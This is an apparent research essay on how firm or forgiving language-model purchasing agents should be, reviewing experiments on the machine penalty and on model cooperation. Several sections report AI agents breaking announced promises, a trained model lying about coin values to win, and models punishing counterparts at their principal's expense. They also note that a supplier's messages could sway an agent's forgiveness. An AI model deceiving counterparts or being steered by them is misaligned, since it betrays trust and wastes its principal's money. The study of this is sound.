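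An explanation is also more convincing when it fits the past behaviour of whoever gives it. Au and Nau recount a British officer's story from the First World War, in which a salvo landed during an informal truce and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. The British could believe him because the German infantry had kept the peace until then.

Language-model agents may accept excuses too readily. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4, a model now several generations old, started cooperating again after a defection when researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. An exploiter could tell an agent the same thing. The agent should therefore ask for evidence it can check with someone else, such as a courier's tracking number.

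## Do people exploit generous machines, and does firmness help?

Most of the models so far assume that counterparts care only about payoffs. People also hold back from exploiting others because they would feel guilty or think it unfair, but they may hold back less with a machine. The tendency to cooperate less with a machine than with a person is called the machine penalty. If the penalty is large, a forgiving agent will lose more than an equally forgiving employee would, and its designer has more reason to make it firm.

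### Trusted but exploited

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) compared how people treat humans and AI agents in nine online experiments. Participants played once, knew whether their partner was a human or an AI, and could not communicate. The AI was built to cooperate about as often as people did.

In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. A trusted second player chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. The extra 30 points were worth $0.60. When the first player was a human, 75% of trusted second players chose the equal split, but only 34% did when it was an AI. They had expected humans and AI to trust them about equally often (79% and 83%), so low expectations of the AI don't explain the gap.

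At these rates, an AI would score higher on average by not trusting people. The first player gains by trusting only if at least 43% of second players return the trust. A human who trusted would average about 53 points, but an AI would average 24, less than the 30 guaranteed by not trusting.

The table shows how often people cooperated in each game, including two that the researchers later repeated in Japan:

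| Game | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust (second player)** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| **Chicken** | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| **Stag hunt** | 86% | 80% | – | – |
| **Reciprocity (final choice)** | 43% | 22% | – | – |

The stag hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines, because a player who defects against a cooperator finishes ahead of them but scores less than by cooperating. The small gap in that game was not statistically significant, which suggests that people exploited the AI for profit and not to beat it.

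In Karpus and colleagues' Reciprocity game, a partner could help the participant only by taking a risk with nothing to gain from it. Participants then chose whether to share the proceeds or keep everything. They shared half as often with an AI as with a human, and those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI. Only about 50 people in each group reached this choice.

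*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither gap was statistically significant among 600 people in Japan. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. An AI that trusted people in Japan would have averaged 39 points, more than it would have earned by not trusting them.

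The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed in Japan, so the penalty may still exist there. The evidence that the penalty is smaller in Japan than in the United States is stronger, but it comes from the Trust game, not the prisoner's dilemma. The study reused the 2021 American data, so it did not retest the original result. Guilt is a plausible explanation for the difference, though the study shows only a correlation.

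Everyone played only once, so the AI could not retaliate in any of these games. The results show that goodwill does little to protect a generous machine, at least in the United States, but the games did not test how people treat a machine that can withhold cooperation later.

### Who receives the machine's earnings

People may exploit a machine partly because they think nobody loses by it. When von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed 160 earlier studies, they found that 132 had told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. They then ran their own experiment in which American participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner. The table shows how often people chose the division that was less favourable to themselves:

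| Partner, and who received its earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| **Human, who kept them** | 29.9% |
| **Machine, an uninvolved person** | 24.3% |
| **Machine, its programmer** | 23.5% |
| **Machine, no information given** | 14.5% |
| **Machine, which kept them** | 13.4% |
| **Machine, nobody** | 9.4% |

When people were ahead of their partner, they would give up about £0.53 to raise a human partner's payoff by £1, about £0.31 if the partner was a machine earning for a person, and almost nothing if no person received the machine's earnings. In some versions, the partner first made a move that helped or hurt the participant. People responded to a machine's helpful moves much as they did to a human's if a person received its earnings, but did not reciprocate if no person did.

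People who had no information also tended to believe what suited them. About 42% thought that nobody received the machine's money, compared with 18% of a separate group who read the same instructions but had no decisions to make. A purchasing agent could therefore say whose money it is spending, if the statement is true. A supplier may find a missed delivery harder to excuse if it knows that a café owner will lose a day's sales than if it thinks it is dealing only with software.

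In follow-up experiments, Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented, and people were still keen to exploit it in the Trust game. A company may be a less sympathetic beneficiary than a person, but even with a human beneficiary, von Schenk and colleagues found about a fifth fewer generous choices towards a machine than towards a person.

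### Always-cooperative, selfish and fair agents

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested whether an agent's character matters. In their study, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before choosing. Some students played one another, and the rest played GPT-4 agents instructed to be cooperative, selfish or fair. The fair agents weighed both sides' interests but slightly favoured their own.

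Students who knew they were facing machines cooperated with the fair agents about as much as students cooperated with one another. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and with the cooperative ones, even though the cooperative agents consistently cooperated and kept their promises. The difference for the cooperative agents was about half a standard deviation. The results were similar when students did not know whether their partners were people or machines.

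This is evidence against the idea that an unconditional cooperator will win people over by example, but it doesn't show that retaliation works. Partners changed every round and never met again, so a fair agent could not withhold cooperation from a student who had defected against it. Some of its defections may have been against people who intended to cooperate.

The fair agents may have worked by changing what students thought was normal. Students who played them expected more cooperation from other participants than any other group did, including those who played humans. Those who played cooperative agents were divided over whether others would reciprocate or take advantage. These expectations correlated more strongly with a student's own cooperation than anything else the researchers measured.

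The fair agents also sometimes agreed to cooperate and then defected. Across all three types of agent, human cooperation was highest when agents broke a few of their promises, about 18% according to the published coefficients. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, so this does not show that breaking promises causes people to cooperate. The agents that never broke promises were mostly the cooperative ones, and those that broke them constantly were mostly the selfish ones, so the pattern may reflect other differences in how the three types behaved. The agents also considered past results when deciding what to do, so people's behaviour may have influenced how often the agents broke promises.

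### One conversation with a firm agent

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, let people play the same partner repeatedly, so the AI could retaliate. Their 234 participants each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Most played against GPT-5.2, and the others played one another. The AI usually opened by cooperating and then followed something close to tit-for-tat. The table shows how often the participants themselves cooperated:

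| Partner | Chat | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | None | 49% |
| **AI** | Once, before the first round | 84% |
| **AI** | Before every round | 85% |
| **Human** | Before every round | 76% |

When people could talk, they showed no sign of a machine penalty. Cooperation was about 8 percentage points higher with the AI than with a human, a difference of borderline significance that shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

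The experiment cannot show whether there was a penalty without chat, because humans played one another only with chat. In a similar earlier experiment, cooperation between humans without chat was only 26%, but one signal in ten misreported a player's move, so the two figures are not comparable.

Without chat, firmness made defection unprofitable but did not stop it. The AI punished a defection by withholding cooperation for 2.4 rounds on average, while human players did so for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. About 40% of participants still behaved as if they had decided always to defect. With these payoffs (T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0), someone who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player averages 150 points per game, while someone who always defects averages 105. At £0.08 a point, defecting cost people about £3.60 in the game that counted for payment.

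People seem to have learned this slowly. Without chat, mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in the first three games to 52% in the last three. A single conversation had a larger effect from the first round. A firm agent may therefore need to tell people how it will respond to defection, since few will learn this quickly enough from experience.

The experiment cannot show which part of the conversation mattered, because in nearly all the chats before a game, the AI both promised to cooperate and warned that it would punish defection. A friendly agent that promised to cooperate without a warning might have done just as well. The comparison between chat and no chat is also a comparison between two laboratories, in Lancaster and Birmingham, as is the comparison between AI and human partners.

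When the AI could talk before every round, it was also more forgiving than it sounded. Players made 108 threats to punish a partner who had just defected, and carried out only half of them. The AI made about 97% of all threats in that version of the game, according to the paper's tables, although the abstract attributes the empty threats to the participants.

Forgiving half of all defections at random would have put the AI just below the 56% ceiling for these payoffs. The highest cooperation therefore came with an agent that spoke firmly but was fairly forgiving in its actions. But the AI decided case by case after talking to people, so this doesn't test any fixed forgiveness rate.

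### Keeping promises

A commercial agent should not copy the fair agents' habit of breaking promises. Developers generally require honesty, and Anthropic's constitution extends this requirement to suppliers as well as customers. A wholesaler that an agent has deceived may also refuse the next order or warn other sellers, whereas the students in Wang and colleagues' experiment never met the same partner twice.

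An agent can be fair without breaking its word if it makes its promises conditional. It might tell a wholesaler, "We will order again next week if this week's drinks arrive." If they don't arrive, the agent can withhold the order and still keep its promise. The AI in Anwar and Georgalos' experiment did something similar. It stated some rule for the game in 98% of its pre-play conversations, and players who stated a tit-for-tat rule then followed it in about 96% of rounds.

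Forgiveness can create a smaller honesty problem. An agent that says it will respond to every missed delivery, but intends to overlook a third of them, is bluffing. It could truthfully say that it normally stops ordering after a missed delivery but sometimes makes exceptions, without saying which failures it will overlook. Nobody has tested whether this softer warning works as well as a strict one.

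An agent that pretends to be human might also be exploited less, but Karpus and colleagues warn that people who are unsure whether they are dealing with a person or a machine might start to exploit real people more. Cooperation was high with an openly artificial partner when people could talk to it, so designers have less reason to disguise an agent as human.

### A generous bot in a group

Firmness is harder to use in a group, where withholding cooperation from a free-rider also hurts everyone else. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed 236 participants in groups of three humans and one bot. In each of ten rounds, each member decided how much of 100 tokens to contribute to a common fund. The fund grew by half, and the four members shared it equally. The bot contributed everything, matched the group's previous average or contributed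 nothing, and participants saw it labelled as either human or AI.

Neither the label nor the bot's strategy significantly changed how much people contributed. Any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. People's contributions typically fell from 40–50 tokens to 30–40 over the ten rounds, whichever bot they had. The comparison of the bots adjusts for what the rest of the group had just contributed, which could hide part of a bot's influence, but the unadjusted averages were also close.

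The generous bot was therefore a poor investment for anyone paying its contributions. Each round, it put in 100 tokens and got back 37.5 of them, losing 62.5. To recover that loss, it would have had to raise each of the three humans' contributions by about 56 tokens, which is more than most groups contributed per person.

Participants saw only the group's total, so they could not single out the bot to exploit or reward it. That may explain why the label made no difference, and it makes the result weak evidence about one-to-one interactions. The bot that matched the average could not single out a free-rider either.

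Costly punishment may help when people can see who did what, but the evidence suggests it is not enough. Mutzner and colleagues describe an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025) in which people believed that all their partners were machines. Punishment alone increased cooperation, but only combining it with rewards removed the machine penalty. An agent that rewards a reliable supplier with a larger order may therefore gain cooperation that penalties alone would not.

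### Why the results differ

The experiments that compared machine and human partners gave people different reasons to cooperate:

| Experiment | Partner | Chat | Could the machine retaliate? | Cooperation with machines compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Karpus and colleagues, US** | One meeting | No | No | Lower, except in the stag hunt |
| **Karpus and colleagues, Japan** | One meeting | No | No | No significant difference |
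| **Wang and colleagues** | New each round | Yes | No | Similar with fair agents, lower with the others |
| **Anwar and Georgalos** | Same throughout each game | Yes | Yes | At least as high |
| **Mutzner and colleagues** | Same group for ten rounds | No | Only against the whole group | Similar |

Chat seems to help, but it is not enough by itself. The cooperative and selfish agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment could also chat, and people still cooperated with them less than with humans. An agent's messages probably matter most when its behaviour gives people a reason to take them seriously.

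Repeated dealings don't always remove the penalty either. Karpus and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which cooperation with an algorithm collapsed once people knew it was a machine. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three games of 50 rounds without chat. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo, but the researchers introduced it as a human, a rule-based program or a language model. The label affected most measures of cooperation. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people do not judge a machine by its moves alone.

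The penalty may affect goodwill much more than self-interest, which would explain most of these results. People feel less guilt about exploiting a machine and are less generous to it, especially if they think nobody loses. But a seller who wants future orders has the same reason to keep a machine's business as a person's. This would also explain why, in long games, students who knew they were playing against computers cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones.

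If this explanation is right, an unconditional cooperator is the design most exposed to the machine penalty, because it relies entirely on its counterparts' goodwill. An agent that forgives at a rate below the ceiling is less exposed, since its counterparts still earn more by cooperating, but it has to make that clear to them.

### An experiment to isolate forgiveness

None of these experiments varied only the forgiveness rate. Wang and colleagues compared personalities that differed in many ways, and Anwar and Georgalos tested only one AI strategy. The generous and extortionate programs that students faced in other experiments also differed in how reliably they returned cooperation.

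A better test would have people play the same openly artificial agent repeatedly, with b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and a known 5% chance that any move goes wrong. The agent would always open by cooperating and always try to return cooperation. Only its forgiveness rate would differ between groups, at 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Every group would see the same messages and know that the same kind of person received the agent's earnings.

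The ceiling in this game is a forgiveness rate of about 0.59, so people who care only about their own payoffs should cooperate at the two lower rates and defect at the two higher ones. If cooperation fell at rates well below the ceiling, people would be exploiting forgiveness even when doing so earned them less. High cooperation above the ceiling would suggest that people were holding back from exploiting the agent out of goodwill.

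Half of each group should also learn the agent's forgiveness rate in advance. This would separate the effect of forgiving from the effect of announcing it, which Anwar and Georgalos could not do. The researchers should compare both the agent's earnings and people's cooperation, since an agent could increase cooperation and still lose money for its principal.

Such an experiment is feasible. If people's average cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, similar to the variation Anwar and Georgalos found, about 140 people in each of the eight versions would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference. That is about 1,130 participants in total, slightly fewer than Wang and colleagues recruited.

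The researchers could also measure the machine penalty by adding human partners who agree to follow the same forgiveness rule. That way, they wouldn't have to mislead participants about whom they are playing. The results would show how much forgiveness people exploit, but not whether an agent is entitled to refuse them.

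## Are present language-model agents firm and forgiving?

A firm agent stops cooperating with a counterpart that keeps defecting, and a forgiving agent resumes cooperating once the counterpart does. Researchers can measure both traits with scripted counterparts. One script always defects, and the share of rounds in which the model cooperates shows how much a persistent exploiter could take from it. Another script defects for a while and then cooperates, to test how often the model resumes cooperating too. After the opening round, tit-for-tat never cooperates with the constant defector and always resumes cooperating with the other script. An agent that forgives one defection in three also always resumes cooperating with that script, but it cooperates with the constant defector a third of the time.

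Returning to cooperation once a counterpart does is a modest kind of forgiveness. Two tit-for-tat players always do this and can still get stuck in cycles of retaliation. A full test should therefore also measure the forgiveness rate, q, towards a counterpart that usually cooperates.

### How models answer each outcome

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked models directly what they would do next. The prompt described a repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), called the moves L and R, and gave the outcome of the previous round. Each model answered 50 times for each outcome. The last column of the table follows from those answers, and gives the long-run share of rounds in which the model would cooperate with a constant defector:

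| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | Cooperates after both defected | Follows the other side back to cooperation | Cooperates with a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0% | 42% | 2% | 30% |
| **GPT-4o** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5** | 0% | About 100% | 54% | About 50% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 26% | 56% | 98% | 43% |

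None of the five combines the two traits. GPT-4o is completely firm but never forgives. Claude Sonnet 4 plays Forgiver, which responds to a defection by defecting once, then cooperates in the next round whatever the other player did. A constant defector gets 5 and 1 from it in alternate rounds, an average of 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. Because the 5 comes first, defecting is slightly better in any relationship that might end. With δ = 0.9, the defector's expected total is 31.1, compared with 30 for a cooperator. Claude gave the same answers when the prompt gave the game a 50% chance of ending after each round, although defecting then has a larger advantage, 7.3 to 6.

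### How models play whole games

Newer Claude models appear firmer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of which lasted ten rounds, and told the models how long each game would last. The table shows how often five of them cooperated after the other side had cooperated or defected, in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. The last two columns apply the earlier formula for two identical players who react only to the last move, using the measured forgiveness rate and then a rate of 1/3:

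| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Long-run cooperation between copies | The same with q = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% | 82% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2% | 67% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 72.2% | 1.5% | 5% | 55% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 62.8% | 0.4% | 1% | 47% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1% | 25% |

The calculated figures are only a guide, since real models respond to more than the last move and often defect when they know a round is the last. But the figures suggest that most of these models would gain a lot from forgiving more. With Axelrod's payoffs, the ceiling on the forgiveness rate in a long relationship is 1/3, many times the rate of any of these models.

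However, the measured rates have two weaknesses. Affonso pooled all the opponents, including programs that always defect. Claude Opus 4.6's rate of 4.5% could therefore mean that it hardly ever forgives anyone, or that it overlooks an occasional lapse and gives up only on persistent defectors, which a designer would be happy with. The pooled figure can't distinguish the two. The leading models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

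The models differed more clearly when they knew which round was the last. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, when nobody could retaliate, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of rounds up to the ninth and never in the tenth. A principal whose agent behaves like Opus could lose money on the last order with a supplier that is about to close.

Models' dispositions also change from one version to the next. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. A firm that upgrades its agent's model may therefore change how the agent treats suppliers without intending to.

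Results for older models vary just as widely. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 especially forgiving towards opponents that defected less than 30% of the time. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, matched models against 240 classic strategies and found them generous but ready to retaliate. The models responded within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy during a game.

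Some of this variation comes from the tests. Llama 3.3 70B played something like generous tit-for-tat when Pal and colleagues questioned it. In Affonso's games, the same model cooperated 14.3% of the time after its counterpart cooperated and 22.2% after its counterpart defected, so the counterpart did better by defecting. The two tests differed in their games, their wording and how much history they gave the model, and any of these could explain the reversal. A single published forgiveness rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different application.

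### Longer records can produce grudges

Judging a defection against a counterpart's whole record works only if the agent uses the record sensibly, and many models do not. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had copies of seven open models play one another in four games, and varied how many past rounds they could see from none to 80. Games ran for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. As the visible history grew, cooperation declined in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds, but in only 20.6% when it could see 80.

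The content of the record mattered more than its length. When the researchers replaced the real history with invented cooperative rounds of the same length, much of the cooperation returned. Their explanation for the collapse is that one stray defection provokes retaliation, and both then stay in the record for dozens of rounds. Cooperation often fell less when models answered without reasoning step by step.

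Training can weaken the effect. After the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one game, its cooperation with 80 visible rounds rose in all four games, by 15 to 79 percentage points. But the fine-tuned models played only copies of themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still resist an exploiter.

Hiding old defections from an agent would restore cooperation but make the agent easy to cheat. It would probably be safer to keep the full record in ordinary software and give the model a short summary, such as "two late deliveries in the last 40 orders". Liu, Li and colleagues did not test such summaries.

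### Partners who never contribute

A more recent experiment tested firmness in a group. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120, everyone faced a known risk of losing whatever they had kept. Researchers placed one model beside five scripted players who never contributed, which made the target impossible to reach and every unit the model paid a waste. For comparison, the table gives the average contribution when all six players were copies of the model:

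| Model | With copies of itself | With five who never contribute | Part of this paid after the target was out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 7.8 | 0.1 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 19.9 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 13.8 | 0.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.4 | 29.9 | 12.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 35.1 | 30.7 | 11.1 |

Claude, GPT and Gemini gave their partners a few chances and then stopped, which is reasonable for an agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted. Qwen contributed more when nobody else did. When playing with copies of themselves, all the models except Grok contributed close to an equal share of the target, so a test that used only copies would not have shown the difference between Qwen and the other three.

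Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk of loss and so no reason to contribute. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 that only its own final payoff mattered cut its average contribution in that case from 20.9 units to 0.3. But at a 10% risk, when groups still do best by contributing nothing, it contributed 19.8 units even with that instruction. When asked separately, several models correctly said which plan earned more at each level of risk, but they went on playing as before. Explaining the mathematics of forgiveness to a model may therefore not change what it does.

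### Reasoning models and costly punishment

Models that reason before answering have tended to cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 one-round prisoner's dilemmas, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16. With reasoning, cooperation fell from 96 to 3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 100 to 96 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Defection is the better choice in a single round, so these results alone are weak evidence about reciprocity. Li and Shirado also ran ten-round group games, telling the agents that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average and groups of four o1 agents earned 740.

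The same experiments tested costly punishment. When one player had treated another badly, GPT-4o paid to punish the offender in 98 of 100 trials, and the reasoning model o1 did so in 59. Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment in the other model families.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared how four models and 1,017 people responded as observers of an unfair division. One player split 30 points with another, and the observer could give up between 0 and 9 of its own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as punishment required more points. The models punished more often than people did, and their punishment rate jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14. The number of points required generally affected the models less. Asking the models to rate their emotions during the task made them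 punish more.

These models were GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models. All are now old, and newer ones may be less severe. But a purchasing agent with the same habits would spend its principal's money to punish a supplier over a trivial slight. An agent's software can prevent this by giving it no way to impose a loss.

### Training an agent to reciprocate

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own score, makes agents greedy. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models this way against copies of themselves, and all ended up defecting in all three games tested. The researchers then adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which works as follows:

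1. The model plays many complete games against its current self or an earlier saved version.
2. For each move, the training program compares the rewards that followed with the average in other games that started from the same random conditions. The difference is the move's "advantage", and the program calculates one for each player.
3. The program gives the move a weight that depends on both players' advantages and on how well the agent has done recently.
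4. It makes moves with positive weights more likely and moves with negative weights less likely, and the process repeats.

The weight in round t is

Aₜ + wγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …),

where A is the agent's advantage, B is the counterpart's, γ discounts more distant rounds, and w sets how much the added term matters. Ordinary training uses only Aₜ. Suppose w = 1, γ = 0.9, and a move costs the agent 1 and gives the counterpart 2. If the agent gained 1 in the previous round, the weight is −1 + 1.62 = 0.62, so training encourages the generous move. If the agent lost 1 instead, the weight is −2.62 and training discourages it. The agent learns to be generous when things have been going well and to hold back when they have not.

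In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to a constant defector. The other two games involve dividing goods that are worth more to one player than to the other. In one, the players can see all the values and propose a division without talking. In the other, each player has private information about what the coins are worth to it and sends one message before proposing. The table shows average scores per round for Qwen2.5-7B over eight training runs:

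| Pairing | Without talking | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained agent and a copy** | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| **Trained agent and cooperator** | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| **Trained agent and defector** | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| **Cooperator and defector** | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| **Two defectors** | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The trained agent does almost as well against a defector as another defector would, and much better with a copy of itself. In one recorded game, it responded to a greedy proposal with one of its own, then cooperated again after its counterpart did. A new agent trained specifically to beat it learned to cooperate. These results are the best demonstration so far that training can make a language model both firm and forgiving.

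But it also exploited unconditional cooperators, as CAPRI does, which would be hard to defend if the cooperator were an honest small supplier. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, and the same method failed completely on another model, Olmo 3 7B. The method also has no setting for the forgiveness rate, so a designer would have to train an agent and then measure the rate it had learned.

### Changing the rules around the agents

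Another approach is to change the game instead of the models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways to do this. With repetition, the same players meet again. With reputation, players meet new partners and see how those partners acted in the past. In mediation, players can let a mediator decide for them according to a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegates and defecting otherwise. Contracts require players to pay one another depending on what they do.

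A contract can remove the dilemma. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 1.50. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.50 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector yields 1.50 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and neither needs to forgive the other.

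Six models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma, in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other's price. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, all with instructions to maximise their own points. The table puts the average results on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happened in a simulation where models that earned more became more common:

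| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, with partners' partners included** | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, partners' own history only** | 0.32 | – |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected, whether or not it reasoned first. Li and Shirado found that reasoning models defected more than other models, but this gap seems to have closed since, because the others now defect too.

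The reputation results suggest caution about relying on ratings. In theory, observers need to know whom a party defected against, but giving the models this information reduced cooperation. They cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Repeated interaction was far better at promoting cooperation, in a setup with a 0.8 probability of another round and three rounds of visible history.

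Contracts and mediation had an advantage because the software running the game automatically enforced every payment and every mediator's plan. Real markets do not always offer such enforcement. A buyer and seller can partly reproduce it with an escrow account that releases payment on delivery, but somebody still has to decide whether the goods arrived.

### From matrix games to negotiation

In a matrix game, each side can see whether the other has cooperated. A wholesaler's message about a delayed van is much harder to classify, and the wholesaler can lie. Piche and colleagues trained a small model to beat GPT-OSS-120B in the coin game with messages, and it learned to lie by saying that scissors beat rock. In that game, this meant that it valued the coins more and should have them. GPT-OSS-120B, on its low reasoning setting, accepted the claim and gave up coins, a weakness that a test where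 agents can only cooperate or defect could not have revealed.

Models that Piche and colleagues told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but did not sustain robust cooperation in the other two games, where there was something to divide. This is probably partly because claiming six coins out of ten is neither clearly cooperation nor clearly defection. Affonso likewise found that a model's cooperation rate did not predict how much it demanded in bargaining games, so bargaining should be tested separately.

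Promises are a further problem when agents come from different developers. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents privately plan a move, publicly announce one and then act in each of ten rounds. In one game, the agents split a restaurant bill, so each could gain by ordering an expensive meal at the others' expense. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements in that game, usually as they had privately planned, but only 15.3% in a game that rewarded coordination. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9% across the six games.

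A single Llama 4 Maverick agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 per round in the restaurant game, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Among four GPT agents, it averaged 0.82 to their 2.37. When the other agents announced that they would order the cheap meal, Llama ordered it, but they ordered the expensive one. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though each agent saw everyone's choices and rated the others' trustworthiness after every round. The researchers caution against using these rates as estimates for deployed systems, but the result shows that an agent can track broken promises without acting on them.

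Matrix games are therefore most useful for ruling models out. A model that keeps giving to partners who never contribute, or that never resumes cooperation after it breaks down, is a poor choice for a purchasing agent. If a model avoids both failures, a firm still has to test it in a realistic simulation with late deliveries, excuses and false claims before trusting it with money.

### Where to set the forgiveness rate

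A prompt is the easiest place to state a forgiveness rate, but the least dependable. Pal and colleagues tested the effect of adding single sentences to their prompt. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost every time. "Maximize your own number of points" had nearly the same effect on three of them, and "Be a saint" made four cooperate unconditionally. An owner who tells a purchasing agent to save as much money as possible could accidentally stop it from forgiving. A counterpart's messages also enter the model's input, so a clever supplier might be able to make the agent too forgiving.

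None of these experiments asked a model to forgive at a stated rate, such as one defection in three. To confirm that rate to within 5 percentage points, a tester would need to observe about 340 responses to defections, and repeat the test after each upgrade.

Training changes an agent more deeply than a prompt does, but so far it is expensive, and it is unreliable, since two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. However, it can teach behaviour that nobody knows how to write as a rule, such as how much to claim when the other side has been slightly greedy, so it may be the better method for bargaining over prices and quantities.

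Ordinary software outside the model is the most dependable place to decide whether to place the next order after a missed delivery. It can store the record, draw the random number and apply the limit for the size of the order. A counterpart cannot get a second draw by arguing with the model, and the forgiveness rate stays the same when the model changes. No experiment has compared the three options directly, so this is an engineering argument supported by the failures of the alternatives.

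If the model reads the supplier's emails and reports whether the goods came, its mistakes will make the software misapply the rule, so the software should take delivery data from the courier or the warehouse where it can. The software also needs to limit every other concession the model can make in conversation, such as a discount, an early payment or a waived refund, because a supplier will otherwise ask for those instead.
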